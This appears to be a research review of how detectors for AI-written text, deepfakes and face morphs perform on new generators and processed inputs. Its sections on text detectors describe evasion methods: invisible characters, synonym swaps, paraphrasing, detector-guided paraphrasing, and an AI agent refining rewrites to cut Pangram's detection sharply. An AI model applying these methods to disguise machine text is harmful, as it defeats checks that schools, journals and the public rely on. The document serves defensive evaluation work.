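Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, after Nakajima and Mizuno had finished their tests. Its replacement, Pangram 4, is six times larger. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, in the company's own tests it detected 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flagged about one human document in 24,000. Other researchers also found few or no false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages presumed to be human. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the next version, 4.1, detected 96.7% of fully AI-written documents with no false positives. None of these figures shows how Pangram 4 would handle a model with a vocabulary as unfamiliar as Muse-Glimmer's was.

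Even Pangram 3.3.2 did well on text that new models wrote from ordinary prompts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested it in June 2026 along with two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 99 passages of about 500 words from short prompts. Of the 297 passages, Pangram missed none, GPTZero two and Originality.ai one.

Epoch AI then showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18% of these. They missed scientific writing most often, at rates of 24% to 29%, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages. So the low detection rates for rewritten abstracts probably overstate how badly detectors do on new models in general. Those rates are still relevant to journals, which receive this kind of text.

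### Newer or better?

The evidence that detection will become harder because language models write better each year is weaker than the failures on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer suggest.

In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) collected English and Russian text from 38 language models. Part of the collection mixes human and machine writing, and a detector has to find the machine-written passages. The team compared detectors' F1 on each model's text with the model's release date. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed passages and false alarms. With one detector, F1 rose by 0.11 per year, whereas it would have fallen if newer models were harder to detect. With a second detector, the rise was smaller and could have been chance.

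Tolstykh and colleagues warn against concluding that newer models are easier to detect, because release date did not appear to matter once they accounted for other differences between the models. The oldest models in the test were small open ones, such as the first Llama, and the detectors had seen few examples of them in training, while newer models such as GPT-4o were well represented. Models that people rated more highly in a public ranking were slightly easier to detect, but they were also the best represented in training.

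The team also tested a detector on whole model families that they had removed from its training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of text it caught changed little, going from 94.1% to 94.7% for a DeepSeek model, from 85.9% to 84.6% for a Mistral model and from 93.4% to 93.2% for a Llama model. Detection may have held up here, unlike on Muse-Glimmer, because the training data still contained many other models from the same period. Nakajima and Mizuno likewise found that detection often carried over between models from the same period. For example, a detector trained on a GPT-4o version from November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3. The DeepSeek result is also weaker evidence because the DeepSeek model is a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen, and Qwen models remained in the training data.

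LLMTrace was finished too early to include GPT-5, so it can't rule out that later models are harder to detect. The retraining results are more informative. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's text caught 97.4% of that model's rewrites, so its writing still differs detectably from human writing. Detectors trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, although few people would consider GPT-4 the better writer. Detectors therefore fail mostly because a model's text is unfamiliar. Quality may matter more in future, since no detector could work if machine text became statistically identical to human text, but these models are still some way from that.

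Defenders can adapt a detector to an unfamiliar model by training it on a few thousand samples of that model's text. But a detector's RAID score depends on how closely its training data matches the benchmark's 11 models, and the score won't fall when a new model produces text the detector misses.

### False alarms that RAID's scoring missed

RAID's attacks have a problem unrelated to age. Researchers usually apply an attack only to machine text and compare the result with unaltered human text, but grammar checkers, web forms and formatting tools also change the characters in human writing. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) applied RAID's 11 attacks to 720 machine documents and 1,440 human ones, then ran nine detectors on the results. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unattacked human text.

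In 22 of the 99 combinations of detector and attack, the attack seemed to improve detection when the researchers used the usual method of attacking only the AI text. When they attacked the human text as well, none of those improvements remained, and detection was significantly worse than with no attack in 39 combinations.

Invisible characters produced the most striking case. The AUC of one simple detector, which measures how probable a text looks to a language model, rose from 0.752 to 0.996 when only the machine text contained the characters, and fell to 0.576 when both kinds did. The detector was mostly responding to the characters. At the 1% threshold, it flagged 98% of the human documents that contained them, and Binoculars flagged 62%. Honest writers rarely put an invisible character after every second letter, so real false alarm rates would be much lower. The attack is also easy to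 undo, since stripping out the characters brought the first detector's false alarm rate back to 1%.

Replacing words with synonyms is harder to counter because no clean-up step can restore the original words. This substitution cut the share of machine text that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%.

For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of language model made more difference than any attack. Binoculars had a perfect AUC on ChatGPT's text but only 0.430, worse than guessing, on text MPT generated by random sampling. That 0.570 gap is about three times the drop caused by the most damaging attack on Binoculars. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of model choice, because it takes the best and worst of 22 small groups averaging about 33 documents, whereas the attack figures use the whole sample. But chance could not produce a gap that large. The hardest text to detect came from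 older models without chat training, which is more evidence that a model need not be new or good for its text to escape detection.

Normal changes in human writing can also cause false alarms. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on human abstracts from 2010 and tested them on later ones, all written before ChatGPT. The share that a detector correctly recognised as human fell from 85.9% for 2010 abstracts to 73.4% for 2020 abstracts. Updating a benchmark's human text is harder than adding a new language model, because anyone collecting it today has to make sure that no machine helped write it.

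### Paraphrasing with and without a detector

Shill and Nandi also found that paraphrasing no longer reliably hides machine text. DIPPER, a paraphrasing program that researchers have used to evade detectors since 2023, raised the AUC of five of the nine detectors, apparently because it leaves its own traces in the text. Yet at the 1% threshold, the detection rates of all nine fell by 3 to 23 points. For Binoculars, the AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%.

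Paraphrasing can raise the AUC while lowering the detection rate at a strict threshold, because the AUC covers every possible threshold. It made the machine texts' scores more alike. Some texts that had looked human now scored above most human writing, while others that had looked obviously artificial fell below the strict threshold. For a university that can tolerate very few false accusations, the detection rate is the relevant measure, and it shows that paraphrasing still slightly helps students who cheat.

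Paraphrasing guided by a detector is far more effective at evading detection than simple paraphrasing. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at a 1% false positive rate. Simple paraphrasing raised detection by 8.57% on the detector RADAR and by 15.03% on Fast-DetectGPT, while guided paraphrasing lowered it by 64.49% and 98.96%, respectively. Across a varied set of detectors, guided paraphrasing lowered detection by 87.88% on average, mostly with only a slight loss of text quality. Shill and Nandi recorded small falls in detection for simple paraphrasing on the same two detectors, but they used a different paraphraser and different texts.

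Those tests used the larger of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detectors as the guide. Although it misses two-thirds of GPT-4's text, it helped text escape much newer detectors. An attacker may therefore not need access to the detector that a school or journal uses.

Commercial detectors are vulnerable too. When Ren and colleagues had an AI agent refine rewriting instructions to evade Pangram, Pangram's detection rate fell from 96.0% to 27.0%. Pangram says that version 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common "humanizers", tools that disguise AI writing, but that figure comes from a static test.

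### How much of the decay secrecy explains

Essentially none of the drop in detection on new models is due to withheld generators. Muse-Glimmer is the clearest case because Meta published its weights. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer's own text caught 97.4%, so up-to-date samples raised detection by 93.6 percentage points. Anyone with suitable hardware could have generated those samples on the day the model was released. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are less open, but anyone could buy text generated by them.

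Companies can restrict access in other ways. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Anthropic's Claude models because Anthropic restricts how customers may use the models' output. Five of RAID's 11 models ran only on their owners' servers, so the published code can't recreate that part of the benchmark once the owners withdraw them. Pangram's training data is also private, so outsiders can't check whether a given failure involves a model whose text wasn't in that data.

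RAID's openness helped researchers find a misleading score. The release included attacked versions of the human texts, so Shill and Nandi could measure the false alarms two years later without having to request data. But openness did not keep the benchmark current, and their sample in October 2026 still came from the same 11 models. To update the benchmark, someone would have had to run the public code on newer models, pay for the text and persuade other researchers to adopt the new version.

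Defenders may not need access to the generator. Ren and colleagues built a detector that adjusts itself using a batch of the unlabelled texts it has to judge. Text from one language model tends to be similar, so the detector can learn to separate it from known human writing. It caught 93.3% of the text that had reduced Pangram's detection rate to 27.0%. The method needs a steady supply of current submissions, which detector companies and large journals have but makers of fixed benchmarks lack.

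## Deepfake detectors on laboratory datasets and on fakes in circulation

A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image in which AI has invented or altered a person's face, voice or actions. Researchers can build a laboratory test set for deepfake detectors by running forgery tools of their choice on footage they have recorded or downloaded. They then know which items are fake and which tool made each fake, and they can publish or withhold the tools.

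The alternative is to collect fakes already in circulation. Real forgers made these, but their tools aren't included, so the benchmark's makers have no generator to release. They often can't tell which program made an item, and they also have to work out whether it is fake. Such collections are rare. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most recent previous set of fake audio from circulation dated from 2022, and the most recent set of fake video from 2023. Earlier collectors searched for media labelled as deepfakes, but most dangerous deepfakes carry no label.

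### Fakes that somebody doubted

Chandra's team gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free service that checked suspicious media, and from posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. Someone had therefore doubted each item, including the genuine ones, so the results apply to disputed media, which are probably harder to judge than a random sample from a social network.

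Seven people labelled the collection. They traced originals, read fact-checks and looked for signs such as malformed fingers or lips out of sync with the sound, and they discarded anything they couldn't settle. When the team leader rechecked a tenth of the items, the leader's judgement differed from the original one on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images. Most of these disagreements were about whether the evidence was good enough. One person said "real" and the other "fake" for at most 2.1% of items.

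The team ran nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, on the new collection and on the test data from the detectors' original papers. These are the averages for each group of three:

| Medium | AUC on the original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The paper reports average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although its detailed video figures work out at 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing scores 0.5 and even a perfect detector reduced to guessing would fall only 50%, from 1.0 to 0.5. The detectors lost about 90% of their advantage over guessing on video and images, and 97% on audio. One audio detector labelled every clip fake, and one image detector labelled almost every picture fake.

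### New tools, background music and captions

New generators caused some of these failures. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models such as OpenAI's Sora, which create a picture by gradually removing noise. As expected with drift, the gap shrank to 5.4% after the team trained the detectors further on part of the new collection, which included other diffusion videos.

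Other failures have little to do with age, because they involve features of circulating fakes that the older test sets never reflected. Video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a video were fake, because their designers had assumed that a video is either wholly real or wholly fake. Even after further training, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music and 7% less accurate on languages other than English. Image detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with text. Forgers could add music or captions long before 2024, and a detector trained on clean English speech would probably have struggled with music then too.

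The study doesn't show how much of the fall each cause explains, because it examined one trait at a time and many errors had no visible explanation. For instance, only about a third of the audio errors involved music, and only 5% of the image errors involved text.

The team further trained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. The best video detector's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and the three audio detectors reached between 0.88 and 0.92. The image detectors barely improved, probably because there were too few images to learn from. Some of the gains come from the detectors fitting this particular collection, since the training and test items shared sources and labellers.

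The team tested 22 commercial models supplied by seven companies, using the versions available in December 2024. The highest accuracy was 78% on video, 89% on audio and 86% on images. No model reached 90%, the team's lower estimate for trained human analysts. The audio figure is probably too high, because some labels depended on the kind of product under test. When the labellers could not trace a clip's source, they called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

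The retrained open-source detectors scored 75% on video and 86% on audio, close to the commercial ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from better training data. If so, a developer with a good supply of recent labelled fakes can largely catch up without knowing which tools made them.

### An opening date of May 2027

The team that released Deepfake-Eval-2024 in March 2025 plans to restrict access to the dataset until May 2027. Until then, applicants must accept terms of use, give an institutional or company email address and supply a link as evidence that they work on deepfake detection. After that, anyone who accepts the terms can have the dataset. The team expects that generators will by then have advanced "far beyond" the fakes in the collection, so that opening it will carry much less risk.

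The planned date implies that the benchmark will be useful for about three years. The team worries that forgers could use the collection to develop fakes that escape detection. But if the fakes become too outdated to help a forger, they are also a poor test of how well a detector handles current forgeries. A score from the summer of 2027 would need to be labeled as a result on fakes from 2024.

The date is a forecast, and nobody has yet tested whether scores on this collection still predict scores on newer fakes. The collection could stop being useful well before the restriction ends, in which case approved researchers would be keeping a stale test private. It could also stay useful after the restriction ends, since forgers don't all change tools every year and old fakes keep circulating.

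It isn't clear how much protection the restriction provides in the meantime. Many of the fakes were already on X, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, so a forger who obtained the dataset would mainly gain the labels and having everything in one place. The dataset's Creative Commons licence also normally lets recipients share copies.

Even a late opening has some value because it will let anyone check the labels and look for accidental clues, as Shill and Nandi did with RAID two years after its release. A published expiry date also gives a benchmark's users a warning that RAID's users never received.

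### DeepSpeak: the same webcams with different tools

Deepfake-Eval-2024 differs from older test sets in almost every way. A cleaner test of drift would keep the type of video the same and change only the forgery tools. DeepSpeak, a laboratory dataset of consenting people talking and gesturing at webcams, comes fairly close. Its makers update it with new tools. They released version 1.0 in August 2024 and generated version 2.0 in April 2025.

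Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, trained one detector on version 1.1 and another of the same kind on version 2.0, then tested each on both versions. They describe the interval between versions as six months, although the dates they give for 1.0 and 2.0 are about eight months apart. The detector examines up to 50 frames of a face individually, then looks for inconsistencies between them, but nearly all of its performance comes from the individual frames.

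The paper calls the AUC "AUROC" and writes it as a percentage, so its fall from 99.7% to 90.2% appears here as 0.997 to 0.902:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.997 | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.902 | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.998 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.945 | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The older detector missed more than a third of the new fakes. It also flagged slightly more genuine videos than before, so a threshold that had become too strict can't explain the misses. A buyer who saw only the AUC of 0.902 could easily underestimate the problem.

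The newer detector also did worse on the other version, 1.1, but for a different reason. It still caught almost all the old fakes but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the genuine videos. The two test sets have no people in common, and the detector seems to have had trouble with the people or recordings in version 1.1. Changing the collection can therefore hurt a detector even when the fakes are easy to catch. In the forward test, false alarms rose by less than two points, so most of the loss there came from the new fakes.

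The experiment mainly measures how a detector performs on fakes made with tools missing from its training data, so its result shouldn't be read as a rate of decay per month. About half of version 2.0's fakes are avatars, which animate a single photograph, and version 1.1 has none. Some of the tools added in version 2.0 are also old. The face-swapping program SimSwap appears only in version 2.0 but dates from 2020, two years before VideoRetalking, which made over a quarter of version 1.1's fakes. Richings and colleagues think the higher quality and greater variety of the newer fakes also contributed to the result.

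### Shrinking, compressing and sharpening

A detector can also fail on fakes from a familiar tool after somebody resizes the picture. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested six open-source detectors on more than 500,000 face-swapped images. They made the swaps from three public collections of face photographs, using SimSwap and another popular program, Inswapper. Both work for Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks and so has an interest in showing that free detectors perform poorly, but they published their code and data.

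The best detector on SimSwap's images was SBI, whose developers trained it on artificially blended photographs instead of real deepfakes. Its AUC was 0.955 on the unprocessed swaps and changed as follows:

- After moderate JPEG compression, it was 0.855.
- After a program had sharpened and restored the faces, it was 0.777.
- After the testers had shrunk the images to at most 128 pixels, it was 0.386.

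The last figure is worse than guessing, which means SBI tended to score the shrunken fakes as less likely to be fake than the genuine photographs. SimSwap made all the fakes, so none of the loss comes from a change of generator.

Shrinking or compressing the fakes made some detectors look better. The AUC of one, MAT, rose from 0.797 to 0.830 on shrunken fakes and to 0.881 on compressed ones. This probably has the same cause as the false improvements that Shill and Nandi found in text detection. Pirogov and Artemev describe processing only the fakes, so a detector that treats compression as suspicious can more easily tell them from the untouched genuine photographs. A fraudster might well degrade only the fake, but honest customers also send small, compressed pictures. The test is static, and it doesn't show how well any detector separates shrunken fakes from shrunken genuine photographs.

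The choice of photographs mattered at least as much as the processing. With SimSwap as the generator for both, MAT had an AUC of 0.988 on one collection of faces and 0.490 on another. Depending on which collection a benchmark used, MAT would have appeared nearly perfect or no better than chance.

### Image generators in order of release

Two tests of detectors for AI-generated images of any subject, not only faces, measure drift over a longer period. In *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025), the researchers sorted 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date into nine groups of four. They trained detectors on the first group and tested them on the second, then trained on the first two groups and tested on the third, and so on. They compressed, blurred, resized and cropped both the fake and genuine test images to make them resemble pictures shared online.

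The best detector had an average AUC of 0.942 on the next group of generators, while the best version of the smallest model averaged 0.818. Performance dropped slightly when early diffusion models arrived at the end of 2021 and much more when the first versions of Stable Diffusion arrived in 2022. Between these drops, detectors performed fairly well on generators they were not trained on. Text detectors follow a similar pattern, failing badly on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer but detecting text from many other new models.

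The most demanding detector took 26 hours to train through all nine steps on one workstation, so regular retraining is practical for anyone who has the images. Pellegrini and colleagues published their code and data and plan to add newer generators. The version they describe stops at August 2024.

More recent evidence suggests that a well-made detector can last longer than the Deepfake-Eval-2024 results imply. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector called FOX. The researchers trained it on 360,000 fake images, more than 98% of them from a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They saved several versions during training and kept the one that did best on Chameleon, an image collection released in December 2024. They then tested FOX on 33 generators whose images were not in its training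 data.

FOX had a mean AUC of 0.961 on all 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 released after Chameleon. It averaged 0.981 on the other 19, so the gap between older and newer generators is 4.7 points. Most of that gap comes from one model, FLUX.2 Klein, on which FOX scored 0.536. Without it, FOX averaged 0.965 on the newer generators, only 1.6 points lower than on the older ones.

| Generators | Mean AUC |
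|---|---|
| 19 older | 0.981 |
| 14 newer | 0.934 |
| 13 newer, without FLUX.2 Klein | 0.965 |

FLUX.2 Klein's images can be detected. DeFake, an existing detector that did worse than FOX overall, had an AUC of 0.865 on them. FOX does poorly on these images, and a user would not see that from its average score.

FOX's training data includes images from GPT-Image-1, which OpenAI released in 2025, so some of the 14 generators counted as "newer" by Chameleon's release date may be older than part of that data. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee accurate classification. On GPT-Image-1.5, FOX's AUC was 0.949, but its accuracy at the standard threshold was 72.9%. An operator would need recent samples to notice the low accuracy and adjust the threshold.

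The amount of drift also depends on the detector. Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained four existing detectors on the same data as FOX. One of them, DINO-MAC, fell from 0.915 on all 33 generators to 0.856 on the newest 14. Another, SPAI, stayed almost level, at 0.822 and 0.825, though it was less accurate than DINO-MAC on both sets.

FOX's results are hard to compare with the sharp drop in detector performance on Deepfake-Eval-2024. FOX's test contains mostly images that a model generated from scratch, and its genuine images come from standard research collections. It has no disputed videos or face swaps taken from social media. Still, in a separate check, the team applied the same compression, blur and noise to fake and genuine images and found FOX more robust than its rivals, so its success probably doesn't depend on pristine files.

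### Commercial detectors in 2026

Customers of commercial detectors can rarely check the advertised accuracy. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, ran five commercial services and 31 other systems on the same 100 images in a study dated July 2026. They picked 79 fakes for difficulty, including face swaps, stills from AI video and real photographs with a small AI edit, and added 21 genuine photographs. These are the results for the commercial services at a threshold of 0.5:

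| Service | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.979 | 98.7% | 14.3% |
| TruthScan | 0.923 | 35.4% | 0% |
| Hive | 0.900 | 30.4% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 0.890 | 83.5% | 9.5% |
| Sightengine | 0.702 | 25.3% | 0% |

TruthScan had a higher AUC than Reality Defender but caught fewer than half as many fakes. It ranked most fakes above most genuine images, but scored many fakes below the 0.5 threshold. A customer could catch more fakes by lowering the threshold, but would need a set of labelled images to choose the new threshold.

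The test is too small to show which service is best. A detector that wrongly flags 13% of genuine images would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 21 genuine images here. The images are unusually small, with 78 of the 100 no larger than 256 pixels on the long side, and low resolution may explain many of the misses. Without results from an earlier year on comparable images, the study can't show whether newer generators have made any of these services less accurate.

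The comparison of 36 systems by Deshmukh and colleagues shows that a score can be misleading regardless of the benchmark's age. One open-source detector flagged all 79 fakes but also 19 of the 21 genuine photographs. Because most of the test images were fake, its accuracy was still 81%, the third highest. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore rank the systems by a measure that gives no credit for calling everything fake.

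### What published generators would add

Publishing a generator could not have kept Deepfake-Eval-2024 current, because its makers never had one. They could publish only samples, but those still helped the video and audio detectors considerably. In the laboratory cases, secrecy explains very little of the detectors' loss in performance. Richings and colleagues name every tool behind both versions of DeepSpeak, and several are free software. The older detector failed because its training set lacked the new tools' output. Likewise, the public OpenFake collection includes 1,000 of the FLUX.2 Klein images that defeated FOX.

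A generator is more useful when a defender needs samples quickly. Richings and colleagues retrained detectors on different amounts of version 2.0. Updating the old deepfake detector worked better than starting from a general image-recognition network when they had videos of only a few dozen people, but worse when they had videos of about 100. What a detector learned from old fakes can also interfere with learning to detect new ones. With half of version 2.0, starting from the old detector cut the F1 on avatars from 0.812 to 0.617.

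A defender with the new tool can make fake videos of 100 people fairly quickly, but one without it must wait for enough fakes to circulate, then find and label them. Richings and colleagues identify this wait as the bottleneck when the wider community can't get a forgery tool. Publishing the tool would shorten the wait, but would also give the tool to forgers who lacked it. A company could avoid that trade-off by releasing samples of the tool's output instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

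Access to a generator also helps researchers find out why a detector fails. Sumsub's team ran SimSwap on three sets of photographs and found that MAT's score depended on which set they used. A researcher can crop a fake taken from social media or compress it further, but can't remake it with a different face to see whether the detector would still miss it.

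## NIST's face-morph tests: a sealed set that receives new attacks

A face morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces and resembles both. Morphs threaten passport security because some countries let applicants supply their own photo. A wanted person can find a similar-looking accomplice with no criminal record and use software to blend their portraits. The accomplice then applies with the blended photo and receives a genuine passport, which the wanted person can use to travel.

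Border checks are weak against morphs. In a study that David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented in May 2026, untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as photos of the fraudster. Teaching people about morphs beforehand improved the result by only 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Face recognition programs have a similar weakness. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that the leading ones have become much more accurate over seven years but hardly any better at rejecting morphs.

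*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) points out that nobody knows how common morphs are. The known cases were discovered during ordinary border and immigration work. The safest remedy is for officials to take the photo themselves. Passport offices that can't do this need software that detects morphs, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been testing since 2018.

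### One photo or two

A passport office processing a new application has only the submitted photo. A single-photo detector checks that photo for traces of blending, such as odd textures around the iris or nostrils. At a border, officials also have a live picture of the traveller, which they can trust because their own camera took it. A comparison-based detector uses both pictures.

*Morphing Attack Detection* (Raja, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparison-based detector called DFR. A face recognition network turns each of two pictures into 512 numbers that represent the face. DFR subtracts one set of numbers from the other, and a classifier judges whether the difference is typical of a morph. The network was not trained on morphs, so it can't have learned the quirks of a particular morphing program, which are nearly all a single-photo detector has to work with.

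### How NIST runs the test

Developers from any country can enter free of charge. They send NIST compiled software, and NIST runs it offline on its own computers. For each image, the software returns a yes-or-no decision and a score from 0 to 1. The developers never receive the test images.

The first results, which Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) MORPH*, published as a draft, cover five detectors from three universities. The team used 12 sets of morphs in three tiers of quality:

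- The lowest tier has 1,183 crude morphs from an online tool.
- The middle tier has nine sets from automated methods.
- The highest tier has 323 morphs that people made by hand with commercial software, and 61 automated morphs that went through a printer and scanner, as photos do in many postal applications.

The team measured false alarms on about a million genuine police mugshots and reported each detector's results on each set separately.

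NIST keeps all the images secret but only some of the methods. The 2019 draft describes the nine automated methods or cites papers about them. The simplest kind lines up the features of two faces and averages the images. By 2025, according to Ngan and Grother, the benchmark included both public morphing methods and "sequestered" ones. Outsiders can therefore rebuild some of the attack generators, but not the sequestered ones or the exact images.

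NIST says it seals the data to test detectors independently on material their developers have never seen. This is a precaution against overfitting. Withholding morphs would do little to prevent misuse, since anyone can download a morphing app.

### Bologna's detector on Bologna's morphs

One of the middle-tier sets came from a morphing tool developed at the University of Bologna, which also entered a single-photo detector. The source photos were sealed, so the Bologna team had not seen them, but it had developed and published the morphing techniques. The detector missed these shares of each group of morphs:

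| Morphs | Missed at 1% false detections | Missed at 10% false detections |
|---|---|---|
| Bologna's own tool | 5% | 0% |
| Three other automated methods ("Complete", "Splicing", "Combined") | 90–91% | 20–30% |
| Four simpler automated blends | 100% | 76–94% |
| The automated method "DST" | 100% | 98% |
| Online tool | 100% | 99% |
| Handmade with commercial software | 100% | 97% |

At this threshold, the detector catches 95% of morphs made with Bologna's tool but is nearly useless on the other methods. A benchmark that used only Bologna's tool would have missed this difference, and so would a simple average over the 11 digital sets, which gives a miss rate of 89%.

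Sealing the images stopped developers from memorising them or tuning a detector on them, but a developer who knew the morphing method could still make similar morphs for training. A high score on a sealed set therefore shows that a detector works on new images, but those images may come from a generator whose method was already covered in training. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that developers need to train and test on morphs from several sources.

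The detector may not have been responding only to the morphing. At the threshold its developers chose, it caught all the Bologna morphs but also flagged 64% of the genuine photos used to make them. At the same threshold, it flagged only 9% of the mugshots and about 1% of the source photos for the other automated sets, so something about the Bologna photos seems to have triggered it. The 5% miss rate comes from a stricter threshold based on the mugshots, and the draft doesn't give the share of source photos flagged at that threshold.

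Printing and scanning also made the detector miss more morphs. At its own threshold, it missed 49% of the printed Bologna morphs and none of the digital ones. With only 61 printed morphs, chance could move the 49% by about 12 points either way, which is too little to explain the whole increase.

These failures are poor evidence of drift, because the detector missed attacks made with unfamiliar methods, whether old or new. It missed practically all of the online tool's morphs, even though they had flaws visible to the naked eye.

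### A fixed set and a growing one

NIST has kept its old sets while adding new ones, so it can measure whether detectors are improving on a fixed set. On the 323 handmade morphs, with a false detection rate of 1%, the best detector missed all of them in September 2019 and 98.5% two years later, catching about five. By November 2022 the best miss rate was 35.7% (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022, *FRVT MORPH*). That result came from a comparison-based detector made by the German company secunet. The best single-photo detector still missed 95.4%.

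New sets let NIST test whether detectors can handle newer attacks. The 2020 edition added morphs from the University of Lincoln. By 2022 NIST was also using a second version of Bologna's tool and MIPGAN-II, which makes morphs with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that compete to produce and recognise artificial images. In May 2026 Mei Ngan, who works on the tests, told the workshop that NIST had recently added two diffusion-based methods.

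Diffusion morphs are an important addition. Kiran Raja told the same workshop that they lack the flaws older methods leave and are the hardest to detect, so developers should include them in training data.

In August 2025, NIST reported that at a 1% false detection rate, the best single-photo detectors caught up to 100% of morphs from software they had trained on, but accuracy could fall to "well below 40%" on morphs from other software. The best comparison-based detectors caught between 72% and 90% across open-source and closed-source morphing programs. In June, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) again listed unseen morphing methods as the main challenge for single-photo detection.

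As with the DeepSpeak results, this gap does not measure a rate of ageing, because even a new public method becomes familiar once developers train on it.

The sequestered methods make the benchmark a better test of unfamiliar attacks because developers can't generate training examples from them. A detector that does well on those morphs has probably learned something general, although a secret method might happen to resemble a public one. But developers whose detectors fail on a secret method can't produce more examples to find out why.

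Some developers are trying to train detectors without the attack generators. At the 2026 workshop, Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana described a detector called SelfMAD. Her team trains it on artificial traces like those that morphing leaves, without making any morphs, and found that this helped it generalise better. The deepfake detector SBI, which is trained on blended photographs, uses a similar idea.

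### What 72% means at a border

Ngan told the workshop that one of the leading comparison-based systems would catch roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. At an airport that checks 10,000 genuine photos a day, the system would raise about 100 false alarms daily. If ten more travellers carried morphs, it would catch about seven of them. Ngan suggested running detectors "behind the scenes" at first, with staff investigating flagged cases afterwards.

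A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms but could make the detector useless. In 2022, the secunet detector missed 9% to 36% of morphs, depending on the method, at a 1% false detection rate. At 0.1%, it missed every morph. NIST's online summary, *FATE MORPH*, now reports miss rates at a false detection rate of 0.3%, which is closer to what a busy border could tolerate.

The 2022 miss rates correspond to catching 64% to 91% of morphs, compared with 72% to 90% in 2025. These ranges suggest modest progress, but they may not cover the same morphs because NIST keeps adding methods. If it added harder ones, a detector could improve considerably and still get a similar score. Comparing different years therefore requires scores on the sets they share, such as the 323 handmade morphs.

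### The Bologna platform

The University of Bologna hosts a second sealed test, the Bologna Online Evaluation Platform, which grew out of an EU project. Raja and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with 5,748 morphs and photographs of 150 people. They paired people who looked alike, morphed their portraits, and retouched many of the results by hand to remove flaws. They also printed and scanned some of the morphs. For the comparison-based test, they photographed the same people at real or mock border gates in a laboratory setting.

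Developers upload their software to a website, and a separate server runs it behind a firewall that blocks all network connections. The platform also shuffles the order of the images, according to *Evaluating Morphing Attack Detectors* (Pellegrini, 2024). As at NIST, the images are secret, but many of the methods are public. The 2020 paper names the morphing programs and the photo editors used for retouching.

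DFR did best on the printed photos. At a threshold that caught 99% of morphs, it wrongly flagged 19.7% of genuine comparisons. Each of the four single-photo detectors would have flagged more than 99% of genuine photos to catch as many. A second photo doesn't guarantee success, though, since two comparison-based detectors that relied on skin texture or surface shape did no better than guessing.

Many of the detectors did worse than in their original papers, and a sealed set can expose this kind of false confidence. Raja and colleagues suggest that the new images were harder and that the detectors were too specialised to their developers' own datasets.

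The platform's founders made the morphs and built several of the detectors they tested, including DFR. This creates a possible conflict of interest, though the results show no obvious favouritism. Bologna's own single-photo detector would have had to flag every genuine printed photo to catch even 90% of the morphs.

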